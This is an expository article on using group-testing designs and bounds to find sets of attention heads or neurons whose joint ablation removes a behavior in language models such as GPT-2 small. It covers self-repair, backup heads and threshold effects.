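# Group testing for finding neural network components that jointly cause a behavior

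## What group testing and ablation are

Group testing finds a few special items in a large collection by testing pools of items instead of single ones. It began as a plan for screening blood, and mathematicians have since worked out how many tests such a search needs in many settings. Ablation is a method from interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. A researcher switches off part of a trained network and checks whether some behavior changes. Researchers usually switch off one part at a time, but they can also switch off fifty at once, which has the same form as a blood test on fifty mixed samples. Group testing might therefore help to find parts that produce a behavior together.

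### Switching off parts of a network

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token. Each layer adds to these vectors. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A higher logit means a more probable token.

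An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes weights for that token and all earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of information from them, and adds the result to the token's vector. An MLP neuron, part of the multilayer perceptron that forms the other half of each layer, works on one position at a time. It computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result sets how strongly the neuron adds its own fixed pattern to the vector. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model long used as a test bed in interpretability research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total, and 36,864 MLP neurons. A component is any such part that a researcher can switch off separately, and n is the number of components under study.

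*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example with one component of each kind. In it, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". Switching off either the head or the neuron makes the completion fail.

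To switch off a component is to overwrite its activation, the numbers it outputs on a given input, while the rest of the network runs as usual. The researcher has to choose what to write in its place:

- Zero ablation writes zeros. It is the simplest choice, but zero has no special meaning inside a network, and a component that normally outputs something far from zero leaves the later layers with an input unlike any they met in training.
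- Mean ablation writes the component's average activation over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled.
- Resample ablation writes the activation that the same component had on another input.

The last of these takes more care and gives more control. One example is the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. They then run the Colosseum prompt, replace one component's activation with its saved Louvre value, and record the logits. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so a component that only responds to the language or topic has much the same value on both, and replacing it changes little. The method therefore picks out components that handle *which* landmark it is. The drawback is that every result depends on the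 pair of prompts, and a different second prompt can pick out different components.

The effect of an ablation can be scored with the logit difference. A standard test sentence in this field is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If it falls from 3 in the original model to 0.5 after an ablation, the model has lost most of its preference for the right name. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure more than the alternatives. Components that raise the logits of all names equally don't affect it, and since each component adds its output to a running sum, contributions to the logit difference also add up approximately. Probabilities are less suitable because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it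 started. The logit difference can fall either because the logit of "Mary" fell or because the logit of "John" rose, so it is worth looking at both separately.

In an exploratory study, the researcher typically sweeps through the model, ablating one component, recording the score, and restoring the component before moving on to the next. Each ablation needs its own forward pass (one run of the model from input to output), so a sweep over n components takes n passes per prompt, plus one or two for the unablated runs. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is 144 passes per prompt, or 14,400 over a hundred prompts, which takes little compute. For the neurons, it is 36,864 passes per prompt. The number of passes becomes a problem when the researcher tests combinations, because the heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and each combination needs its own pass for every prompt.

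### Testing in pools

In the 1940s the United States wanted to screen large numbers of drafted men for syphilis. A good blood test existed, but nearly all results were negative, so most tests yielded very little information. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed mixing the samples of several men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool with one test, and after a positive result each man in the pool is tested individually.

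The number of tests this saves depends on how rare the disease is. If each man has it independently with probability p, pools of g men require an average of 1/g + 1 − (1 − p)^g tests per man. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019) give this formula in *Group Testing*, their survey of the field, now in a second edition (May 2026). At a prevalence of 1 percent, testing a thousand men in pools of 11 takes about 196 tests on average. With pools of three, the scheme requires fewer tests on average than individual testing as long as fewer than about 31 percent of the men are infected.

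The same scheme works for heads. If 3 of the 144 heads are responsible for a behavior, and ablating any one of them removes it, we can first divide the heads into 18 pools of 8 and ablate one pool at a time. A pool is positive if ablating it removes the behavior. At most three pools are positive, so we then ablate at most 24 heads individually. This takes at most 42 tests instead of 144. In general, if k of n heads are responsible, the best pool size is about √(n/k), and the worst case is about 2√(nk) tests.

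Dorfman's scheme is adaptive because the second round depends on the outcomes of the first. A scheme with more rounds can use fewer tests by halving the set of candidates each round. For example, suppose there are eight heads, numbered 0 to 7, and head 5 alone is responsible, but the researcher knows only that some head is.

1. Ablate heads 0 to 3. The behavior survives, so the responsible head is among 4 to 7, and no test is necessary to confirm that.
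2. Ablate 4 and 5. The behavior disappears, so the head is one of these two.
3. Ablate 4. The behavior survives, which leaves head 5.

This method, called binary splitting, finds one responsible item among n in about log₂ n tests. To find several, the researcher removes each item found and starts again on the rest. Finding three responsible heads among 144 takes at most 28 tests, including those that check whether any remain. A refinement that goes back to the mathematician Frank Hwang first divides the collection into k equal parts, because a test on nearly everything is almost sure to be positive and so gives little information. With three parts of 48 heads each, the maximum falls to 24 tests.

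A non-adaptive design fixes all pools in advance. It gives up the chance to react to outcomes, but all the tests can run in parallel, an attraction for ablation because a graphics processor can run many differently ablated copies of the same prompt as one batch. For a single responsible item among eight, three fixed pools are enough. Write the numbers 0 to 7 in binary and form one pool per digit, from the items that have a 1 in that place:

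- heads 4, 5, 6 and 7
- heads 2, 3, 6 and 7
- heads 1, 3, 5 and 7

The outcomes then spell the answer. Head 5 is 101 in binary, and it produces positive, negative, positive.

The method fails when two heads are responsible, because heads 1 and 4 together produce the same three outcomes as head 5 alone. Designs for larger k therefore use more pools and usually draw them at random. A simple way to read the results is to rule out every item that appears in a negative pool. If a positive pool then has only one item left, that item must be responsible.

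### How few tests can suffice

There is a floor that no design can get under, and the argument for it takes only a few lines. A test has two possible outcomes, so m tests have at most 2^m possible sequences of outcomes. Whoever reads the results has nothing else to go on, and each sequence leads to one answer. If any k of the n items might be the responsible ones, there are C(n,k) possible answers, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. To tell them all apart, 2^m must be at least C(n,k), and therefore

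m ≥ log₂ C(n,k).

This is the counting bound. It also holds for adaptive designs, because choosing later pools based on earlier outcomes does not increase the number of possible outcome sequences.

For the 144 heads and k = 3, there are 487,344 candidate triples. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 18.9, so no method can guarantee finding the right triple in fewer than 19 tests. Halving within thirds takes 24, which is fairly close. Accepting some risk of error does not reduce the number of tests much. Aldridge and colleagues explain that when all sets are equally likely, the chance of naming the right one after m tests is at most 2^m / C(n,k). This limit is 54 percent for 18 tests and 7 percent for 15.

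The bound grows only logarithmically with n, which is why group testing is attractive for large networks. GPT-2 small has 256 times as many neurons as attention heads, but the bound for finding three responsible components rises only from 19 tests for heads to 43 for neurons. A sweep of single ablations would need 256 times as many tests.

Whether a design with all its pools fixed in advance can reach the floor was an open question until Coja-Oghlan, Gebhard and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal group testing*, settled it for large n. Let k grow as a power of n, k = n^θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The number of non-adaptive tests required is then, in the form that van der Hofstad, Müller and Riddlesden (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing*, use,

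max{ 1/ln 2 , θ / ((1 − θ) ln² 2) } · k ln(n/k).

The threshold is sharp. With one percent fewer tests, the probability of recovering the responsible set goes to zero as n grows, regardless of the test design or the amount of computation used to interpret the results. An efficient algorithm can recover the set with probability approaching one if there are one percent more tests than the threshold and they follow a suitable design.

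The first term in the braces is the counting bound again, because k ln(n/k) / ln 2 equals k log₂(n/k), the leading part of log₂ C(n,k). The second term comes from the chance that other responsible items mask a responsible item's effect on the tests. Suppose that every item joins L pools, with pool sizes chosen so that about half of all tests come out positive. A given responsible item then shares any one of its pools with another responsible item about half the time. With probability 2^(−L) it shares all L of them, and its status then doesn't affect any outcome. To keep this from happening to any of the k responsible items, L has to exceed log₂ k. Since L is about (ln 2)·m/k in this design, m has to exceed k ln k / ln² 2, and substituting k = n^θ gives the second term.

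The two terms are equal at θ ≈ 0.41. For large n, a fixed design needs more tests than an adaptive one only when θ is above this value. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues also proved that two rounds of testing are enough to reach the counting bound.

Three heads out of 144 correspond to θ ≈ 0.22, well inside the range where fixed designs need no more tests than adaptive ones in the limit of many heads. With only 144 heads, however, the formula gives 16.8 tests, fewer than the counting bound of 19, because it drops terms of order k that matter at this size. The efficient algorithm also relies on an intricate arrangement of pools that, to the knowledge of Aldridge and colleagues, nobody has tried in experiments. For plain random pools and the strike-out reading described above, the proven requirement is up to 1.44 times as high.

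Pooling loses its advantage when responsible items are common. Aldridge (2018), in *Individual Testing is Optimal for Nonadaptive Group Testing in the Linear Regime*, showed that if each item is responsible with some fixed probability, however small, so that k grows in proportion to n, no non-adaptive design with fewer than n tests can bring the probability of error to zero. Testing each item singly is therefore optimal. In any design that saves even one test, some item has at least a fixed chance of being hidden, meaning that every pool it is in contains another responsible item, so the results carry no information about it. Aldridge adds that this unavoidable error can be tiny when fewer than a tenth of the items are responsible, so pooling may still be useful in practice. However, Bay, Price and Scarlett (2020), in *Optimal Non-Adaptive Probabilistic Group Testing in General Sparsity Regimes*,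 showed that for large n, a design that saves any fixed percentage of the n tests almost certainly fails. They also proved that the optimal number of tests in general is the sharp threshold above or n, whichever is smaller.

Applied directly to 144 heads, the threshold reaches 144 tests at about 22 responsible heads. This is only a rough guide, but it suggests that fixed pools offer little benefit for a behavior that depends on a sixth of the heads. However, the results concern exact recovery, and a researcher who accepts a few wrong entries needs far fewer tests when the responsible fraction is small. Adaptive testing also requires fewer tests than testing items one at a time until about 38 percent of the items are responsible.

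### One responsible item is enough

Every number so far depends on the classical rule that a pool is positive as soon as it contains one responsible item. Under this rule, a negative pool contains no responsible items. The rule is close to true for syphilis, since one infected sample makes the mixture positive. Van der Hofstad and colleagues treat it as the simplest case, t = 1, of a broader rule in which a pool needs at least t responsible items to be positive.

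Two heads in a network can do the same job, so that either one alone keeps the behavior going. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such a pair as an OR gate and point out that ablating only one of the heads has no effect on the output. If heads 2 and 5 in the earlier eight-head example are such a pair, ablating heads one at a time finds nothing. Ablating all eight removes the behavior, so a halving search seems reasonable. Heads 0 to 3 test negative because head 5 is still running, and the search moves to heads 4 to 7. Heads 4 and 5 test negative because head 2 is still running, and the search moves to heads 6 and 7. Head 6 tests negative, so the search returns head 7 by elimination, even though head 7 has no part in the behavior.

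## How an ablation becomes a yes-or-no test

The halving search ended at head 7 because a pool can test negative even when it contains a head that helps cause the behavior. To handle such cases, a search needs an exact definition of when a pool is positive and which sets of components count as causes.

### The test function

Let S be any set of components and v(S) the model's score after a researcher ablates all of S, for instance the logit difference averaged over a hundred prompts. With a chosen cut-off c, the test function is

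f(S) = 1 if v(S) < c, and f(S) = 0 otherwise.

When f(S) = 1, the model has lost the behavior and the pool S is positive. *ObserverBench* (2026), which ablates groups of heads in GPT-2 small, calls S an "ablation mask". The function f depends on the prompts, the replacement values, the score and the cut-off, so changing any of them gives a new function, possibly with different causes. A search makes sense only if ablating nothing leaves the behavior intact and ablating all n components removes it.

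Most of the theory also assumes that f is monotone, meaning that if ablating S removes the behavior, ablating any larger set containing S removes it too. A breaking set is a set whose ablation removes the behavior. It is minimal if no smaller set within it is also a breaking set, and a joint cause is a minimal breaking set with two or more members. In the eight-head example, where either head 2 or head 5 alone is enough to keep the behavior going, the only minimal breaking set is {2, 5}.

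When f is monotone, a pool is positive exactly when it contains every member of at least one minimal breaking set, so the list of these sets determines the outcome of every possible test. For example, eight heads allow 256 pools. If {2, 5} is the only minimal breaking set, the 64 pools that contain both heads are positive and the other 192 are negative.

Monotonicity also reduces the number of tests needed to verify a suspected joint cause. Suppose that ablating five heads removes the behavior. To show that all five are necessary, it is enough to ablate each group of four and check that the behavior remains, because every smaller subset lies inside one of these groups. Including the first ablation, this takes six tests, while checking every subset would take 32.

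Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy network in which this kind of shortcut fails. Six components each output a bit, and the network outputs 1 if an odd number of these bits are 1. Components 2 and 3 always output the same bit, so they cancel. Keeping components 1, 2 and 3 reproduces the network's output, and dropping any one of the three no longer reproduces it. But 2 and 3 can be dropped together, because component 1 alone gives the right output.

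They also proved that a stricter test is monotone by construction. It requires the kept components to match the full network for every input in some region, whatever values the removed components take within a range that includes their true values on those inputs. Putting a removed component back cannot break the match, because its true value was already one of the allowed replacements. The proof also needs the range to include every mixture of values from different inputs. Certifying only robustness to replacements took about 5,400 seconds on average for an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, compared with 0.1 seconds for a search with plain zero ablation. For language models, monotonicity is therefore an assumption, and components that work against a behavior can violate it.

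### Why redundancy looks like a joint cause

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task, as combinations of three kinds of gate. Each gate has one receiving component and several senders. In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if all the senders are present. In an OR gate, one sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, the senders' contributions add up.

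These names describe what sustains a behavior, but an ablation tests what removes it, so "and" and "or" switch places. If the behavior needs both A and B, ablating either one removes it. Each is then a minimal breaking set by itself, a pool is positive if it contains at least one of them, and classical group testing applies unchanged. If either one is enough for the behavior, the researcher has to ablate both A and B to remove it. The pair is then a joint cause, and its members are substitutes for each other rather than components that depend on each other.

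The same reversal appears in the philosophy of causation. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses an example in which an arsonist drops a match, lightning strikes, and a forest burns down. If the fire needed both, each is a cause, since without it there would have been no fire. If either was enough, neither is a cause under Halpern's definition, and only the pair is. One objection, found in *What caused what?* (2017), is that this arguably reverses the logical structure of the two cases. Halpern considers it arguably an advantage that the definition can tell them apart. The dispute matters little for a search by ablation, because the reversal comes from the measurement.

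Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that standard interpretability methods systematically miss causes when several similar ones are each sufficient to produce the effect. Real models have this kind of redundancy. For completing the John and Mary sentence, GPT-2 small has three heads that promote the right name and eight documented backups for them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this as a test case.

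Once the researcher applies a cut-off, an ADDER gate behaves like something between an AND gate and an OR gate. Suppose that five heads each add 0.6 to a logit difference of 3, and the cut-off is 2. Ablating one head leaves 2.4, so the test is negative. Ablating any two leaves 1.8, so the test is positive. The test therefore follows a threshold rule, in which a pool is positive if it contains at least t = 2 of the k = 5 responsible heads. A threshold of t = 1 gives the AND pattern, and t = k gives the OR pattern.

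Threshold structures can have a very large number of joint causes. Halpern discusses a candidate who wins a vote by 17 to 2. Any eight of the 17 supporters could change the result by switching to the rival, so there are 24,310 minimal sets of voters. Two numbers, k = 17 and t = 8, describe this rule completely and much more briefly than a list of those sets, which is why threshold group testing has its own designs.

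### Restoring components instead of removing them

Resample ablation, which put activations from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum run, is called "noising" by Heimersheim and Nanda. A researcher can also do the reverse, called "denoising", by starting from the Louvre run, which doesn't produce "Rome", and inserting activations from the Colosseum run to see which of them restore that answer.

Restoring heads instead of ablating them reverses which cases single-head tests can detect. If either of two heads is enough for the behavior, restoring either one brings it back, so single restorations find both. If the behavior needs both heads, restoring one doesn't bring it back because the other is still corrupted. When ablating any t of k heads removes the behavior, restoring it from a state where all k are corrupted takes k − t + 1 restorations. In the example with five heads and a cut-off of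 2, two ablations remove the behavior and four restorations bring it back.

Chen and colleagues claim that noising recovers the complete AND and ADDER gates in a circuit, while denoising recovers the complete OR and ADDER gates. They test connections between components, replacing only what one component receives from another. Their argument about OR gates depends on the search method. A greedy search removes connections one at a time and makes each removal permanent if the output barely changes. Under noising, it removes the first sender of an OR gate because the second is still enough, then keeps the second because the output now depends on it. The search order therefore determines which sender it recovers. A method that uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect with all the others intact recovers neither sender.

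To tell the gates apart, Chen and colleagues run both noising and denoising and compare the two resulting circuits. Connections that appear only in the noising circuit are labeled AND, those only in the denoising circuit are labeled OR, and those in both are labeled ADDER. The labels are reliable only if the circuits are about the same size. If the denoising circuit is much smaller, for example, many ADDER connections are missing from it and are mislabeled AND.

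The experiments used GPT-2 small, with three tasks and three search methods. The gate labels were checked by removing one or two connections into the same receiver and measuring the change in the output. For AND gates, removing two did about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little, and for ADDER gates, removing two did much more than removing one. Removing a whole circuit found by both directions harmed performance more than removing one of equal size found by noising alone, at sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections. This is what one would expect if noising leaves substitutes behind. The combined circuits also varied less between runs with different random seeds.

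The combined circuits performed the task in isolation no better than the noising circuits did, and Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as largely theoretical. Their most suggestive finding is that AND gates mostly join heads with different functions, while OR gates almost always join heads with the same function, such as several induction heads (heads that continue a repeated pattern) feeding one later head. The proportions of gate types depend on the search method, so they don't measure how common redundancy is in the model. The greedy search found AND, OR and ADDER connections in nearly equal numbers, whereas a method that learns which connections to keep found mostly ADDER connections.

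### Breaking sets and sufficient sets

Real circuits combine AND and OR gates. For example, a behavior might need component C and either A or B. Ablating only A or only B leaves the behavior intact, but ablating C alone removes it, and so does ablating A and B together. The minimal breaking sets are therefore {C} and {A, B}.

When the researcher ablates everything else, C together with either A or B is enough to preserve the behavior, so the minimal sufficient sets are {A, C} and {B, C}. No single component is sufficient. Sweeps that ablate one component at a time and sweeps that keep one at a time therefore both miss A and B. The claim about what each direction recovers doesn't cover this case, because Chen and colleagues derive it for gates whose receiver feeds the output directly.

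For any monotone f, the two lists determine each other. One set hits another if they share at least one member. The minimal breaking sets are exactly the minimal sets that hit every minimal sufficient set, and the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that hit every minimal breaking set. In the example, the minimal sets that hit both {A, C} and {B, C} are {C} and {A, B}.

Ablating S leaves the behavior intact exactly when the remaining components contain some minimal sufficient set. S therefore breaks the behavior exactly when it includes at least one member of every minimal sufficient set. By the same argument, a set of components is sufficient for the behavior exactly when it includes at least one member of every minimal set whose ablation breaks the behavior.

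Engineers have long used this fact to study the reliability of machines. They distinguish series systems, which need every part, from parallel systems, which need only one, as *Constructive covers of a finite set* (2020) explains. They call a minimal sufficient set a minimal path set, and a minimal breaking set a minimal cut set. Marichal (2014), in *Structure functions and minimal path sets*, gives an example with four parts in which the path sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4} and the cut sets are {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Because every set in both lists is a pair, testing single components in a network with this structure would find nothing, whether by removing them or by keeping only them. A researcher would have to test combinations both ways.

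*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives a related result about the minimal sets of input features that fix a classifier's prediction and the minimal sets that can change it. Any feature that appears in a set of one kind also appears in a set of the other. Likewise, for components under a monotone f, complete lists of the minimal sufficient sets and the minimal breaking sets contain the same components, but the lists can differ greatly in length. If a behavior needs ten functions and a different pair of interchangeable heads can perform each one, there are ten minimal breaking sets of two heads each and 1,024 minimal sufficient sets of ten heads each. A researcher who wants the complete structure would do better to look for the breaking sets.

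Hadad and colleagues use the duality to find a lower bound on circuit size. Their algorithm tests whether ablating small sets of components, up to three at a time in the experiments, breaks the behavior. It then computes the smallest set that contains at least one component from every breaking set found. No sufficient set can be smaller. If the computed set is sufficient, it is a smallest possible circuit. This happened in some of their runs on image classifiers.

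The duality holds when both lists come from a single monotone function f and the same kind of ablation. Denoising usually breaks this condition because it uses a different baseline. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, the completion needs both the attention head and the neuron, so the only minimal sufficient set should contain both. Yet Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoring the neuron alone in a corrupted run is enough. The neuron's saved activation comes from a clean run, where the head had already supplied "Nobel", so the restored value already reflects the head's output. In general, denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, whereas noising finds all of its necessary parts.

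Denoising is also a valid yes-or-no test, with its own minimal sets of components that restore the behavior, but a researcher can't use it to calculate the minimal breaking sets of the ablation experiment. To test sufficiency with the same f, the researcher has to ablate everything outside the candidate set in the clean run. For ten heads in GPT-2 small, that means ablating the other 134 heads at once. It can also be unclear what "everything outside" should include. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) avoids this test for that reason, and describes the complement as particularly hard to define for single components.

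### Choosing the cut-off

The same circuit can behave like an AND gate or an OR gate, depending on the cut-off. To test their search methods, Chen and colleagues built a toy transformer in which two heads contribute 1 and 1.5 to an output of 2.5. With a cut-off of 2, ablating either head brings the output below that, so each head is a cause on its own and the circuit behaves like an AND gate. With a cut-off of 0.5, the output falls below it only if both heads are ablated, so the circuit behaves like an OR gate. With a cut-off of 1.25, ablating the larger head is enough, but ablating the smaller one isn't. The larger head is then the only minimal breaking set, and the smaller head isn't part of any cause, even though it supplies 40 percent of the output.

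In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar choice when they apply the three gates to the language models Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They treat ADDER gates as OR gates in one type of circuit and as AND gates in another, so that the formulas contain only "and" and "or". This sets the threshold at one end of its range or the other.

Backup heads raise the same problem, because they often replace only part of what the researcher removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components made up for about 70 percent of the loss. If a head contributes 2 points to a score of 3 and a backup replaces 70 percent of those 2 points, ablating the head leaves a score of 2.4. The head is then a single cause if the cut-off is 2.5, but part of a joint cause if the cut-off is 2 and ablating the backup as well brings the score below 2.

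Raising the cut-off can add positive pools but never removes any, so every minimal breaking set at a low cut-off contains at least one minimal breaking set at any higher one. A low cut-off, which defines "lost" strictly, tends to produce larger joint causes that are harder to find. A higher, more lenient cut-off tends to produce single causes.

Zero is a natural cut-off for a logit difference, since below it the model prefers the wrong answer. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports that ablating the three main name heads and their eight backups together gives GPT-2 small a margin of −0.369, so the model prefers the wrong name. These eleven heads are therefore a breaking set at a cut-off of zero, though not necessarily a minimal one. For subject–verb agreement, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* counts a model as correct only if it prefers "is" after "The key" and "are"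 after "The keys". A test using "The key" alone would miss the loss of agreement in a model that always prefers "is".

Other behaviors have no such obvious boundary, and a relative scale may be more useful. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the formula

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is a logit difference. A result near 1 means that the model behaves as it does on the clean prompt, and a result near 0 means that it behaves as it does on the corrupted one. A cut-off of 0.5 then has the same meaning for prompts with very different logits.

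A cut-off can mislead on any scale. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a discrete measure can make important contributors look irrelevant because none crosses the cut-off alone, or can attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to cross it. They generally recommend continuous measures for exploration and consider discrete ones better suited to confirming a circuit that the researcher already suspects. Group testing uses a discrete measure to explore, so the warning applies to it. Storing v(S) for every pool is a sensible precaution. If the design is non-adaptive, the researcher can then apply several cut-offs to the same runs and see which causes persist. An adaptive search needs a cut-off before it starts, because each outcome determines the next pool.

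The table lists the rule and the kind of design for each structure, assuming that f is monotone.

| What the behavior needs | When an ablation pool is positive | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| All of k components (AND) | It contains at least one of them | Classical group testing |
| Any one of k interchangeable components (OR) | It contains all k | Search for a single joint cause by repeated splitting |
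| Enough of k equal contributions (ADDER) | It contains at least t of them | Threshold group testing |
| Several functions, some with substitutes (mixed gates) | It contains all of at least one minimal breaking set | Complex group testing |
| A large enough sum of unequal contributions | The contributions it removes push the score below the cut-off | Designs that use the measured size of the effect |

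## Evidence that components act jointly in language models

The right design depends on how large the joint causes in real models are, how many there are, how much they overlap, and how closely the effects of single ablations add up to the effect of ablating the same components together. Let r be the number of components in the largest minimal breaking set and s the number of minimal breaking sets. Nobody has measured r and s for a whole language model, since even the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 2^144 subsets. Existing studies either ablate a few chosen groups or test every subset of about a dozen preselected components.

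### Self-repair in GPT-2 small

When a researcher ablates a component, later components receive a different input, and their outputs can change in ways that preserve the behavior. This effect, called self-repair, makes the measured effect of an ablation smaller than the component's real contribution. A backup component contributes little in the intact model and much more once another component is ablated.

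The best-documented case is the John and Mary sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested it with zero ablation on 96 prompts, repeated for four random samples of prompts. The intact model scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John". The table shows how much of this margin disappears when the three primary heads, the eight backups or all eleven are ablated.

| Ablated heads | Sum of the single-head losses | Loss when ablated together |
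|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

For random sets of the same size, the two columns are roughly equal. For the eleven heads, the joint loss is almost twice the sum. Ablating the primaries leaves 2.29 and ablating the backups leaves 2.27, so with a cut-off of 2 both tests are negative. Ablating all eleven leaves 1.27, which is positive. If the test is monotone, every minimal breaking set among these heads therefore contains at least one primary and one backup. This would be hard to detect by ablating heads one at a time, because the average loss per head is 0.06.

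In the intact model, the primaries' own outputs add 2.52 to the margin, the backups' add 0.57, and those of the remaining 133 heads subtract 0.77 in total. After the primaries are ablated, the backups add 1.68 and the remaining heads add 0.39. The eight documented backups therefore account for only part of the repair. Their contribution rises by 1.1, and that of the other heads rises by about as much in total, probably in part because some heads that had worked against the right name now do so less.

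These eleven heads are also not clearly a breaking set at a cut-off of zero, because the margin is still 1.27 in favor of "Mary" and the model still scores the right name higher on 71 percent of the prompts. *Mechanistic Tomography* found a negative margin for the same pool, most likely because it used different prompts or replacement values.

### Finding backups by conditional co-ablation

If a researcher already knows the primary heads, there is a cheap way to look for their backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compares what each candidate head does with the primary set P in place and with P ablated:

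1. Run the intact model and store its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and measure how far the logits move.
3. Ablate all of P together and store the new logits as a second reference.
4. With P still ablated, ablate each candidate as well and measure how far the logits move from the second reference.
5. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 4, and rank the candidates by the difference.

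In symbols, if z(A) stands for the logits after ablating the set A, candidate u gets the score

E[z(P) − z(P ∪ {u})] − E[z(∅) − z({u})].

Here E measures the size of a change as its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. This variance is then averaged over prompts. Computing E does not require a correct answer. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, however important it is.

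The number of passes grows linearly with the number of candidates. With three primaries and 141 other heads, the method takes 283 passes per prompt in addition to the intact run, whereas testing each candidate with each primary separately takes 567. For 48 prompts, the full procedure took about six seconds on GPT-2 small and six minutes on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads.

The reason for ablating P first is that measurements on the intact model can be blind to a backup, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this with a small construction. Let q be 1 while the primary set works and 0 after its ablation, let b be the backup's activation, normally 1, and let the output be

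q + (1 − q)·b.

While q = 1, the factor (1 − q) is zero, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the derivative of the output with respect to b is zero. An irrelevant component that also has activation 1 but doesn't appear in the formula has the same activation, derivative and single-ablation effect as the backup. Any score computed from those three numbers, whether in an ablation sweep or a gradient-based shortcut, must therefore rank the two equally. Once q = 0, however, the output is b, and ablating the backup removes it.

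A second result says what the subtraction measures. Call the interaction of two components the effect of ablating both minus the sum of their single effects, and define interactions of larger sets in the same way, as whatever the smaller sets leave unexplained. The change in u's effect on the logits when P is removed is then exactly

the sum of I(R ∪ {u}) over all non-empty subsets R of P,

where I is the interaction. For three primaries the sum has seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one set of four. The method obtains their total without measuring any of them, so it can't say which primaries a backup covers for, and terms of opposite sign can cancel.

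*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested the ranking with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. The new score reached 0.941, compared with 0.603 for single ablation, 0.665 for the best gradient-based score on the intact model, and 0.758 for measuring effects only after ablating the primaries, without the subtraction. The result depends on ablating the right heads. Ablating other sets of three heads instead, matched for depth and for the size of their effect on the output, gave an average of 0.40 across 16 sets. Ablating a single primary head was enough to reach 0.94.

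Despite the high AUC, only four of the eight documented backups were among the top eight heads, and six were in the top 20. Some of the other highly ranked heads may be real backups, however. With the primaries ablated, holding the eight documented backups at their intact-model outputs removed a further 0.57 of the margin, while doing the same to the method's top eight removed 0.90.

Information from the intact model can also be useful, since the impossibility proof concerns only facts about one component at a time. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the primaries gave an AUC of 0.93 without any ablation, but ablating the heads chosen this way matched the effect of ablating the documented backups less well.

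Outside this one circuit, the evidence is weaker. Across twelve tests on four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the score's rank correlation with independently measured repair was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, each method started with four induction heads and proposed ten more heads to ablate. Averaged over model families, the ten from conditional co-ablation did 6.7 times as much additional damage as ten random heads, compared with 6.9 times for the best gradient-based method. Conditional co-ablation also has to be given the primary set, which is already part of the joint cause, so it can't be used when no member of that cause is known.

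### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

If a group of components is small enough, a researcher can test every subset of it. Yavuz (2026) did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* for groups of 12 MLP neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The behavior was answering a two-step question, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the right answer is Scar. Each test used resample ablation, which replaced the chosen neurons' activations at the last token with their values from the simpler question of who the main character is. A test was positive if the model then scored "Simba" above "Scar".

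Ablating all twelve neurons changed the preferred answer for 28 of the 32 questions that the models could answer. Ablating twelve random neurons from the same layers never changed it. The smallest subset that changed the answer ranged from one to six neurons in Qwen, one to eight in Llama, and one to seven in Gemma. One neuron was enough for eight of the 28 questions, and two were enough for another six. Testing every pair among the twelve would have missed the other 14, which needed at least three neurons.

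Yavuz found two minimal sets with no neuron in common for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. Such pairs were more common when the model preferred the right answer less strongly. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with an initial margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This pattern is exploratory, since Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, but it makes sense because more small sets can reach the cut-off when less has to be removed.

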